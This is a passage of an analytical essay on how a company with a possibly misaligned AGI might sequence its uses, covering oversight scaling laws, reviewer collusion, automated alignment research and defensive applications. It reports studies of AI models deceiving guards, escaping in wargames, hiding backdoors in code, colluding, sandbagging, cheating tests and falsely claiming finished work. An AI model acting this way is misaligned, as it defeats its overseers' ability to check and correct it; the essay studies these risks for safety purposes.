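K. Eric Drexler, who influenced Barstad, questions whether anyone needs a single general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some of these systems would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. Drexler's example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe is translation. He argues that a translator can draw on broad knowledge of the world and still keep to its task.

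Like Barstad, Drexler would use models that predict what people approve of. Unlike Barstad, he expects the narrow programs, or services, to come from ordinary, increasingly automated research and development before anyone builds a general agent. The company already has its AGI and would be asking a system that might sabotage the services to write them. It can still work toward Drexler's design by handing each recurring task to a tested service as soon as one exists and asking the AGI to do less and less. Drexler says that services reduce the problem of controlling an AGI but don't solve it, and that they could help someone build a dangerous agent.

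### How much stronger can the checked system be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseen system pulls ahead. They had AI models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten games for each one it loses. They also took each model's general ability from a public ranking on the same scale. From the results they estimated how often oversight would succeed when the final opponent is 400 points above the first guard in general ability:

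| Game | The guard's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but this is almost no oversight because a judge who tossed a coin would succeed half the time. In the other games, a guard that guesses almost never wins. The chance of success generally falls further as the gap widens.

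The code result matters most for reviewer programs, and it is less clear than it looks in the table. The 10% comes from lines fitted to the results. In the games, even the strongest attackers won barely half the time against the weakest guards. Stronger models succeeded more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked. The faults in working programs were no harder to notice when a stronger model had written them. An AGI would have no trouble writing working code, so this source of improvement would run out. But the hidden faults were often obvious to humans, and a superhuman programmer might hide them far better.

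Engels and colleagues also asked whether several small steps are safer than one large one. In *nested oversight*, a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next. Suppose that a guard has a 600-point advantage over an equally able opponent, that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the final system is 1,200 points above the first guard. Their formula then gives:

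| Steps | Points per step | Success per step | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 600 | 50.0% | 25% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52% |
| 7 | 171 | 92.2% | 57% |
| 12 | 100 | 94.7% | 52% |

Smaller steps make each check easier, but every extra step adds another chance to fail. Seven steps are best here. As the guard's advantage grows, the best step size approaches about 174 points, roughly the gap at which the stronger player wins 73% of the time.

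Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when the guard has no advantage over an equally capable opponent. In this example, that step would succeed about one time in a thousand. The company should therefore look for kinds of work where checking is much easier than cheating before deciding how quickly to move to harder work. With machine-checked proofs, the guard's advantage is so large that the gap in ability hardly matters.

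In Barstad's scenario the company can't choose its steps freely, because it has only people and a superintelligence, with perhaps some older AI models in between. The numbers also come from models told to act deceptively, and the formula treats each step as independent, so it can't represent a system that passes one check in order to sabotage the next.

### Errors that multiply

When people check each new reviewer program with an earlier one, the programs form a chain, as the steps of an argument do. If a result depends on ten links and each has a 97% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. With twenty links, it is 54%. For a chain of ten to be 97% reliable, each link has to be about 99.7% reliable. To support that figure, the company would need to plant about a thousand triggers instead of a hundred, and its program would have to catch them all.

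A second check on every link helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it catches 80% of the faults that the first check missed, the chance that the ten-link chain holds rises from 74% to 94%. If a third of those faults are ones that neither check can detect, the chance rises to only 87%.

Barstad's networks can also support a conclusion by several routes. He suggests estimating a network's reliability by randomly marking each step right or wrong, according to its probability, and checking whether the steps marked right still support the conclusion. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often they do. The estimate is about 93% for two separate routes of ten links each, provided the routes share no steps and no mistaken assumptions.

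All these figures assume that faults occur by accident. A hostile system would put its fault where assessors are weakest. If assessors catch 99% of false steps in algebra but only 70% of those about probability, a single false step about probability has a 30% chance of getting past them, however high their average accuracy is. This is a strong reason for Barstad's rule that an argument may use only a few fixed forms. It is also a reason to keep chains short by testing each new tool directly, even when an earlier tool has approved it.

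### Reviewers that fail together

Adding judges to a panel helps little if they all make the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven judges. A weighted vote raised the accuracy of human panels from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method significantly improved AI panels, even with more judges. When similar AI judges discussed a case, a correct judge who was outnumbered switched to the wrong answer more often than an incorrect judge switched to the right one. This pattern reversed in diverse panels, which supports Barstad's advice to use systems with different designs.

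Reviewers can also collude. Two copies of a misaligned system share the same aims, so one may deliberately overlook the other's sabotage even if they never communicate. Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile and that people can easily disrupt it. OpenAI's experience in July suggests that disrupting it is harder in practice, since agents it meant to keep apart exchanged tens of thousands of messages. However, those agents were far more alike than the varied services Drexler has in mind.

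The company can make collusion risky by mixing planted faults into the work it sends for review. A reviewer that stays silent about its copy's sabotage must then tell that sabotage apart from the planted faults, or it will stay silent about those too and soon be caught. Narrow reviewer programs are safer still, because a program that can only look for rare triggers has little capacity to recognise an ally.

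Human assessors share blind spots too, and a program that accurately predicts their judgements also reproduces their mistakes. Barstad would give extra weight to people who are hard to convince of contradictory claims. But to find these people and test the predictions, the company has to show some assessors the system's most persuasive arguments. It should choose assessors who have no authority over the system, and use arguments about questions whose answers the company already knows.

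## Using the system for alignment research

A reviewer program makes the system's work easier to check, but it doesn't resolve doubts about the system's aims. Alignment research could, because it covers both how to build AI systems that share human aims and how to tell whether an existing system does. The company rated proposals for safety research as high risk, the same as running a laboratory, because people can hardly check them and may build the next system on them. It now has to decide whether the benefits justify using the system for this research early despite the risk.

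### The case for an early place

Most tools protect against one route to harm. The trigger finder, for example, protects against sabotaged code. Misalignment causes nearly all the later risk, so a way to detect or remove it would make almost every use of the system safer.

Suppose again that the final step's risk of 20 points comes from a 50% chance of misalignment and a 40% chance of catastrophe if the system is misaligned. If research produced a test that exposed four in five misaligned systems, and the company cancelled the final step whenever the test found one, the risk would fall to 4 points. The carry-over factor would be 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the checking program in the earlier calculation.

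Speed is another reason to use the system for alignment research. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, AI systems that people can use safely help make the next ones safe. If only the first loop runs on AI labour, Carlsmith expects it to outpace human safety researchers.

Carlsmith's argument assumes that making superintelligence safe may take a great deal of difficult work, and that people may have to do it quickly. A long global pause would give them more time, but he doubts they will manage one. He also thinks it is easier to build a system that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts than to align a superintelligence. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) argues that if people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build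 this weaker system and then use its help. They might be able to build it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence by themselves.

The plan works best in what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", where AI systems are capable enough to improve safety greatly but can't overpower humanity, given the precautions people take. He thinks it is unclear whether people will get to use such a period or whether it will last. The company's AGI might be in the sweet spot. Barstad's superintelligence is probably past it, so Carlsmith's argument gives much less support to using that system for research.

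### The case against

The earlier objection to Barstad's approach, that a system must already be aligned to help with alignment, applies here too. Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith quotes, say such a plan "has an ordering error".

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has a different objection, which applies even if the system isn't hostile. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) compares people who ask an AI to solve alignment to a client in a comedy sketch who orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink, and can't be made to see that this is impossible. Wentworth thinks these people don't know which questions to ask, and can't reliably train a system to do expert work because they can't distinguish it from work that only sounds expert. He also thinks they won't notice when they have failed, so they can't improve by trial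 and error. He advises people to learn more about aligning very capable systems themselves, since even partial understanding would make them better clients.

A reader of the essay replies that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If this were mostly false, the reader argues, even a person who had solved alignment couldn't convince anyone. The reader still expects outsourcing to help only developers who move one step at a time and have strong protections against deception. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* explains why checking might be only slightly easier. In 2021, many people who followed Yudkowsky and Christiano's debate about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive couldn't tell who was right. Readers of AI-written research could likewise find reasonable points on every side and have no way to settle them.

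If the system is misaligned, it also has more reason to cheat here than on almost any other task. The company would be asking it to design the test that could get it switched off and the training that would shape its successor. The system might do honest work on other tasks and undermine only the work on safety, which Carlsmith calls *differential sabotage*. In that case, the factor of 0.2 would rise towards 1 when the company needed it to be low.

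The arguments on both sides are too broad if they treat alignment research as a single use. Ways to check the research range from automatic scoring to further argument alone, depending on the part, and the company can assign different parts at different times.

### Experiments with a measurable target

Some alignment research aims to improve a number, such as how often a model lies under pressure. People choose the test, and a program calculates the score.

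Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this kind of work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, power seeking, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each failure, four agents surveyed earlier research, and then five others looked for a remedy in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five repeated the same cycle:

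1. Propose a training method and describe it in a short paper before seeing any result.
2. Wait for an AI monitor to approve the code.
3. Train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
4. Send the model to a separate program for scoring, and share the result with the other agents.

The scoring program used three to five tests for each failure, and the agents never saw the questions. For each test, it measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean across tests. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

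For all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved on the original model in an extra test that the agents didn't know about. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always worked in conversations where another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each published on at least one of the failures. The humans had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, in 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

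The researchers don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. This is unsurprising, since a first attempt scores zero if even one test doesn't improve. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If 150 equally good methods were each measured with a typical error of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, but it only weakly supports the claim that they have better ideas than experts.

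In a smaller trial that comes closer to the company's situation, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The gap in overall alignment may be much larger, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising the audit score itself and the audit covered only those ten failures.

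Research of this kind can come early, soon after the first reviewer programs. People should choose the tests, keep some of them secret, and try the methods on small models that could do little harm. A better score may mean that a model has become better at hiding its misbehaviour. Carlsmith mentions a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating but did not remove it.

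### Interpretability tools

*Interpretability* research tries to understand what a model is doing by examining its internals. With a good enough tool, people could find out whether the AGI is misaligned, which is the uncertainty that makes every other use of it risky. Even if they couldn't judge a piece of its research, they could look for signs that it was trying to deceive them.

People can test such tools, though less directly than a training method. Carlsmith lists two kinds of experiment researchers have already done. In one, they changed features a tool had identified inside a model and checked whether the model's behaviour changed as expected. In the other, they tested whether auditing methods could find hidden objectives in language models.

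The company could combine these with its procedure for accepting reviewer programs. Staff would train hidden aims into 50 small models and leave 50 others without any. The AGI would write a detection tool without seeing the models. Staff would then count how many of the hidden aims the tool found, and could easily reject a tool that found none.

A tool that found all 50 would be harder to judge. An aim that people trained into a small model may look quite different from one that an AGI developed by itself, and the AGI could build a tool that worked on everything except systems like itself. Carlsmith raises the possibility that it might also change its internal states to mislead the tool. As with reviewer programs, the company should get a competing tool from another source, and let either tool raise an alarm but neither clear the AGI. It should also avoid training the AGI against the tool's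 alarms, since this could teach the AGI to avoid detection, as in Baker's experiment.

These tools belong after the first measurable experiments, which give the company practice in using hidden cases to test methods, and before any research that people can judge only by thinking about it.

### Open-ended and conceptual research

Much research has no score to improve. Researchers have to choose a promising question, decide what evidence would answer it, and notice when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call *shadow evaluation* to test whether agents can do such research. They gave an agent the main question of an unpublished paper on AI, and the paper's authors reviewed the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

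They did this for two papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both results, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and neither spent half of its budget.

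The agents had also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach, so more AI review would not have been enough.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on the same questions, so they were unusually able to find faults. A company that asks its AGI a question nobody has studied won't have such reviewers.

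The main agents in this study and the successful agents in the study by Chen and colleagues all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The standards differed, since beating a researcher's first idea is easier than writing a paper for a leading conference. Even so, the contrast suggests that success on measurable targets is weak evidence that the same model can handle an open question.

Conceptual research is even harder to check. Carlsmith uses the term for work that people can't test by experiment or formal proof at the time they need to judge it, such as predicting new forms of misalignment or deciding whether results from weak models apply to much stronger ones. People can judge such work only by thinking and arguing about it, and they have often failed to agree in similar fields, such as philosophy and futurism.

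He therefore proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test whether AI helps people find the ones they had missed. They could also withhold recent results in string theory from a system's training, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the system to reproduce them. Such tests would show whether debate and similar methods help people judge arguments beyond their own expertise. They can't show that the methods work on alignment, where there are no known answers to check against.

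Of the three, conceptual research should be the last the company gives to the AGI, and its own staff should do as much of it as possible. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a safe automated researcher won't require major conceptual advances. If he is right, the company can wait until its methods of checking are much better before it asks the AGI for conceptual research.

### Work that is wrong without intent

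An AI system can mislead people about safety without having any hidden plan. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), examines what could go wrong even without sabotage. It focuses on the overall judgement that a new system is safe enough to use, which requires people to decide how much each test reveals about behaviour they can't safely observe.

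Some errors will survive their review, and Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why this could happen more often with AI research than with human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems also make mistakes that a human wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more work than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult to follow.

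Even a set of correct papers can lead to the wrong conclusion. Suppose people give even odds that the next system is scheming, then read ten papers whose results are each twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence about the system, the chance of scheming is still about 5%, and a hundred more papers based on that assumption would hardly lower it. Copies of one AGI are likely to share assumptions, so the company learns less from a large number of their papers than it might expect.

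In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. In alignment research, people may discover an error only by using a misaligned system, when it is too late to correct anything. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI systems must learn to do these hard-to-check tasks reliably before people depend on them, and that neither of the leading methods for training them to do so is ready.

### Cheating, sabotage and withheld work

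*The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), another essay by Wentworth, argues that deliberate scheming by early powerful systems is a fairly small part of the total risk from AI. A reply argues that stopping such systems from escaping or sabotaging research deserves a substantial share of safety work. The company has more reason than most to prepare for sabotage, because it has no good evidence about its system's aims.

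So far, researchers have mostly measured cheating to get a better score, which is deliberate but much less ambitious than sabotage. Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read the full record of all 1,601 runs, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by luck. In ten, it built training data that imitated a test, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and that was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

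Agents cheat far more when they can't succeed honestly. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of attempts. Alignment research may contain many problems that the system can't solve, so the 2.4% is probably too low for harder work.

The figure also includes only the cheating that Chen and colleagues caught. Their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed each case of cheating. If it had been misaligned, it could have protected its own copies. These figures don't measure how often a system with long-term aims of its own would sabotage research, or how often people would notice.

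A misaligned system could also hold back its best work, which developers call *sandbagging*. Gasteiger and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in 2025 that automated researchers can do this subtly. Sandbagging can look like a lack of ability. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested stopped with most of their budget unused, as a sandbagging system might. Poor judgement is a more likely explanation, since models from two developers failed in much the same way, but the results alone can't rule out sandbagging.

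If the system holds back on research, the company can respond more easily when the results are measurable. People who can score the results can train the system to improve them, and another developer's AI may show that better results are possible. Carlsmith treats it as an open question whether a scheming system could still hold back on work that people can check. Holding back is harder to address on conceptual questions, because nobody knows what the system's best answer would look like.

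When the company plants faults in finished research to test its reviewers, it needs two sets of faults. One set should resemble the mistakes that AI systems make. Skilled people and other AI systems should create the second set, hiding faults where they would do the most damage.

### How the risks change the order

Carlsmith's argument for doing experiments first can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose measurable experiments carry 0.2 points of risk themselves and have a carry-over factor of 0.8, while interpretability tools carry 0.8 points and have a factor of 0.6. Suppose also that conceptual research carries 3 points. If its conclusions are sound, they halve all later risk, and if they are wrong, false confidence raises it by 20%.

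If the company starts with conceptual research, suppose that half the conclusions it accepts are wrong. The average factor is then 0.85. If it first does the other work and uses it to improve its checks, suppose that only a fifth are wrong, so the factor is 0.64. With a final step of 20 points, the totals are:

| Order before the final step | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Conceptual research, experiments, interpretability | 11.9 |
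| Experiments, interpretability, no conceptual research | 10.4 |
| Experiments, interpretability, conceptual research | 8.4 |

In this example, conceptual research is worth doing last, but doing it first is worse than leaving it out. Doing it last helps only if the checks have improved by then. If half the accepted conclusions were still wrong at the end, the total would be 10.4 with or without conceptual research.

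As with sabotaged tools, the company has to ask how many accepted conclusions would be wrong *if the system is misaligned*. An honest system might reduce the share of accepted conclusions that are wrong to a fifth, while a hostile one might get nearly all its false conclusions accepted. In that case, the company should leave conceptual research to people, however useful the AGI's answers seem.

### Faster AI as a side effect

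Alignment research can also make AI systems more capable. *Automated AI R and D and AI Alignment* notes that many alignment tasks, such as debugging complex code and obtaining good training data, are typical of machine learning in general. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully also makes it a better product. Agents like those in the study by Chen and colleagues could just as well optimise scores on a test of ability. Kirgis and colleagues mention evaluations in which agents had already beaten human experts at tasks such as improving the training of small language models.

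AI companies report that their systems already do a growing share of such work. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, but it used its own models to make the ratings. In *Research acceleration*, also from September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", which completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. Both accounts cover AI research in general, so they are better evidence of faster AI development than of progress on alignment.

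A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capability research may always be easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can ultimately measure capabilities by revenue or industrial output and can recover from a failed attempt. They must rely on human judgement to assess alignment, and a failure there may be permanent. Chen and colleagues expect a similar gap. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took about 30 minutes to train, but some failures may appear only when a system works for days, which would make each experiment slow.

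Carlsmith doesn't think these concerns should hold back safety research much, for two reasons. Safety researchers can concentrate on using AI labour well once it exists, without trying to make it arrive sooner. Companies also already spend so much on capability that safety projects probably add little to it. The second reason is convincing for a small outside group, but much less so for a company that may have the first AGI, because its discoveries could move the whole field forward and its rivals might copy them.

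The company can count this effect as an increase in the background hazard. In the example above, the measurable experiments alone would lower the final step's risk from 20 points to 16. If the published methods helped rivals enough to add 0.1 points a month to the background hazard, the extra risk would cancel this gain after 40 months. At 0.5 points a month, it would do so after eight months.

The company can reduce the effect by starting with research that detects misalignment, since a test for deception is less useful to a rival than a better training method. It can publish the tests and their results but keep the training methods private, or share the methods only with developers that take similar precautions. It should also restrict who can change the tests its research agents optimise for, because the same agents would do capability research if someone replaced a test of honesty with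 a test of programming skill.

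## Using the system to reduce other dangers and gain time

Alignment research may help rival AI projects and so raise the background risk of catastrophe. Using the AGI for other tasks could lower that risk by making it harder for hackers, pathogens, hostile governments or other AI systems to cause a catastrophe. If this works, the company can also spend longer checking its AGI carefully, because each extra month carries less risk.

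How much these uses can achieve depends on how high the hazard is. Ord's figures for the main human-made dangers other than AI total 8 points over the century, or less than 0.01 points a month if spread evenly. But the dangers may be concentrated in a shorter period. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect very rapid technological development even if AI systems never learn to improve themselves and computing power soon stops growing. If all 8 points fell within ten years, the hazard would be about 0.07 points a month, not counting any from rival AI projects.

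### Protective technologies first

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) introduced *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order. In biology, he would promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

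Suppose a new biological weapon becomes possible in month 24 and a defence against it in month 27, leaving the world exposed for three months. Speeding up the defence by four months closes this gap, but speeding up both by four months doesn't shorten it. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that when AI is progressing quickly, even a small speed-up could reverse the order of two capabilities in this way. It adds that one group can often speed up a protective tool by itself, while delaying a dangerous one is more likely to need wide agreement.

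*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommends advancing defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A vaccine is defensive because it limits the harm from something else. Screening built into a DNA printer is a safety technology because it makes the printer itself less dangerous. Low-emission energy is a substitute for fossil fuels. The approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives, and the paper concludes only that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach and emphasises how technologies interact. That emphasis fits the company's problem, because a tool's value depends on which uses come after it.

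Bostrom also applied the idea to superintelligence. He wanted it early because it could help with many other risks, and because people would have to face its own dangers eventually. The second reason is weak if people can use the wait to make superintelligence safer. The company's checking tools and alignment research are meant to do that, so the company has to compare their benefit with the background hazard during the wait.

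### Repairing software

The system could search the software of hospitals, power grids and other AI developers for flaws that hackers could exploit. For each flaw, it would supply an input that triggers it and a patch that fixes it. People can check both by running the program on that input before and after patching. They should also require a proof, or at least extensive tests, that the patch leaves the program's other behaviour unchanged, because it puts code written by a possibly misaligned system on other people's computers.

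These checks cover only the flaws that the system reports. A misaligned system could report 99 flaws correctly and keep the hundredth for itself. The company can have another developer's AI search the same code, then closely examine any serious flaw that only the other AI finds. One missed flaw may be an accident, but a pattern of missing the flaws most useful to an attacker would be suspicious.

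A patch doesn't protect anyone until they install it. The company can update its own servers within days, but hospitals may be much slower. If a fifth of the unpatched hospitals install the patch each week, about 11% of hospitals are still vulnerable after ten weeks. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

This use can easily be turned to attack, because an input that proves a flaw is real is also a good starting point for exploiting it. The company should therefore send these inputs only to the software's maintainers and withhold the details until most users have installed the patch.

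### Biological defence

Forethought suggests AI tools to screen orders for synthetic DNA and to detect the spread of a dangerous virus early. Early detection helps because infections multiply. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner means there are only an eighth as many cases to deal with.

The company can ask the system for a narrow program that looks for unusual patterns in health data. Staff can test it on past outbreaks withheld from the system and on simulated ones. If health authorities keep their existing methods and use the program only to raise additional alarms, a sabotaged version could waste their time but couldn't cancel an alarm from those methods. Such a program could be useful within weeks of receiving data. A vaccine takes much longer because people have to test and manufacture it, and a sabotaged one could harm everyone who receives it.

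Some work on biological defense requires knowledge that would also help an attacker. A screening program has to tell dangerous DNA from harmless DNA, so people who can study it closely may learn what it misses. Vaccine designers need to understand how a pathogen overcomes immunity. Outbreak detection requires health data but hardly any knowledge of how to make a pathogen, so the company should rate it as a separate use and start it long before vaccine design.

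### Forecasting and policy analysis

A forecast can be a very narrow output. If staff write the questions and the system may answer only with a whole percentage from 0 to 100, each answer carries less than seven bits of information. The staff can score the answers once they know what happened.

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A system that gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01. If it believes 90% but says 10%, it scores 0.81. Over a thousand forecasts, this one lie would worsen its average by only 0.0008, which nobody would notice. A good record therefore shows that the system can forecast well, but not that it will be honest about the question that matters most to its plans.

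Acting on a forecast can also make it impossible to check. If the system predicts that a rival would break an agreement, the company may never propose one, and nobody finds out whether the rival would have kept it. Staff can quickly build a record of the system's accuracy on questions about the next month, but the questions they most need answered may be about the next five years.

Even so, forecasts could help early by warning people of a danger while they can still prepare. Forethought also hopes that systems with a strong, trusted record could give opposing parties similar expectations about the future, which would make it easier for them to cooperate.

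Policy analysis is riskier because the system has to explain itself. Karnofsky describes two ways an AI system might deliver a better solar panel. It could give detailed instructions that nobody understands and point out that its instructions have worked before, or it could explain the engineering so well that people can work out the rest, which he calls *legibility*. A legible policy analysis is easier to check, but it also gives a misaligned system more text it can use to persuade readers. The company can reduce this danger by asking the system for specific facts and calculations that staff can verify, and having the staff write the recommendation.

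The same analysis could help people do harm. A report on the weak points in a country's institutions would be useful to people who want to take power as well as to those who want to repair the institutions.

### Negotiating and verifying agreements

AI developers may race even if they would all prefer to slow down, because none trusts the others. According to Forethought, negotiators often miss the best outcome when time is short, there are many parties, or they can't exchange information openly. An AI system could take everyone's private information into account without revealing it. It could also inspect sites for violations without revealing other secrets, which a human arms inspector might leak.

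If the company's own AGI mediated the talks, a possibly misaligned system would learn every party's secrets. A small program can sometimes do the job instead. Suppose two developers would each pause work if the other did, one for up to six months and the other for up to four, and neither wants to reveal its limit. The AGI could write a few lines of code that take both limits and output only whether both sides would accept a three-month pause. Each side can read the code, and they can run it together on a computer that the AGI can't reach, which leaves the AGI with almost no influence on the talks.

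Verifying compliance with an agreement is harder. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centres and five of them break it. A tool that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other sites would raise about 24 alarms, of which only four or five would be genuine. The parties can test the tool by staging violations at their own sites, but they also need inspectors acceptable to all of them to investigate the alarms. Such an agreement would probably take many months to reduce the hazard, even if the software were ready on the first day.

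Forethought warns that some coordination tools could also help small groups gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. Tools for making binding commitments could lead to a race to extort opponents with credible threats, or could commit humanity to choices before it is wise enough to make them. A misaligned system that secretly controlled a verification tool could create false alarms between rival governments.

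### Karnofsky's order

Two of the uses Karnofsky lists for the AI of his invented company, Magma, together address the dangers from that AI and from less careful developers. Alignment research makes Magma's later systems safer, and Magma can share the methods with its competitors. Defensive work helps everyone else detect and withstand dangerous systems. For example, Magma's AI could repair software and produce tools that show governments and companies signs of dangerous activity. If many safe AI systems were working in the economy, a misaligned one would also have to compete with them for money and influence.

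Magma postpones most defensive work until it has a reliably aligned system. Until then, it concentrates on alignment, protects its systems from theft, seeks deals with other companies, and gives others evidence of how large the danger is. Demonstrating that a system misbehaves under certain conditions is a useful early step, because other developers can repeat the experiment.

Defence in this plan mainly serves to gain time. Karnofsky stresses that the safe systems, with the people and resources behind them, must together be at least as powerful as the unsafe ones. The power required will change over time, so Magma may need several rounds of defence and further alignment research. The plan would fail if attackers could do catastrophic damage with a small fraction of the defenders' resources. Governments would then have to prevent anyone from deploying dangerous systems.

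If a company can't establish whether its AGI is aligned, following this sequence strictly would postpone most defensive uses indefinitely. Karnofsky mentions limited AI systems as one way around this. Magma might train some systems not to plan many steps ahead, or reward them for plans that people approve of rather than for results. Such systems would be less useful and less dangerous than Magma's best ones, but they might be good enough for some defensive work.

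### Forethought's order

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers the order in which AI could transform the world. AI might have modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence. Or AI agents might first speed up research and the economy, and people would learn to manage them by trial and error. AI could also begin by changing how people find information, make decisions and cooperate, which might prepare them better for whatever follows.

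Forethought considers the sudden path unusually dangerous because people would face superintelligence without better tools for cooperation or safety research. It suggests speeding up applications that contribute little to superintelligence, and thinks tools for reasoning would generally be good to have early, though badly built ones could mislead people on a large scale.

This is a good argument for caring about the order, but Forethought is less sure which order is best, and says only that it "might be pretty malleable". Barstad's scenario resembles the sudden path, since his developers already have a superintelligence. They would have to build the protective tools with the system they don't trust. Forethought's advice is therefore most useful in the years before such a system exists.

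*Which questions can't we punt?*, a related essay with some of the same authors, recommends working now on the strategy questions that people must answer before AI can greatly help with strategy, and leaving most others until then. The authors define that point as roughly when humanity's capacity for strategic research has grown a hundredfold, and guess that it is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

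Questions about dividing up distant galaxies or designing laws for life alongside superintelligent agents can wait. The authors would start work now on which AI applications to speed up, whether AI might seek power before it is superintelligent, and how to keep society's checks and balances working. They recommend a low-effort first attempt at many of the postponed questions, in case postponing them is a mistake.

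The rule depends on AI help being good when it arrives. The authors themselves want to avoid early systems that end up "burying us in convincing-seeming slop". This problem is more serious for the company. It can leave a question to its AGI only if it can check the answer, which rules out the question of when to trust the AGI. Its staff should settle that question before they use the system's strategic advice.

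### Giving defenders the strongest models first

AI developers faced a decision of this kind in 2026. A model that can find flaws in important software helps whoever uses it first, and Anthropic chose to start with defenders.

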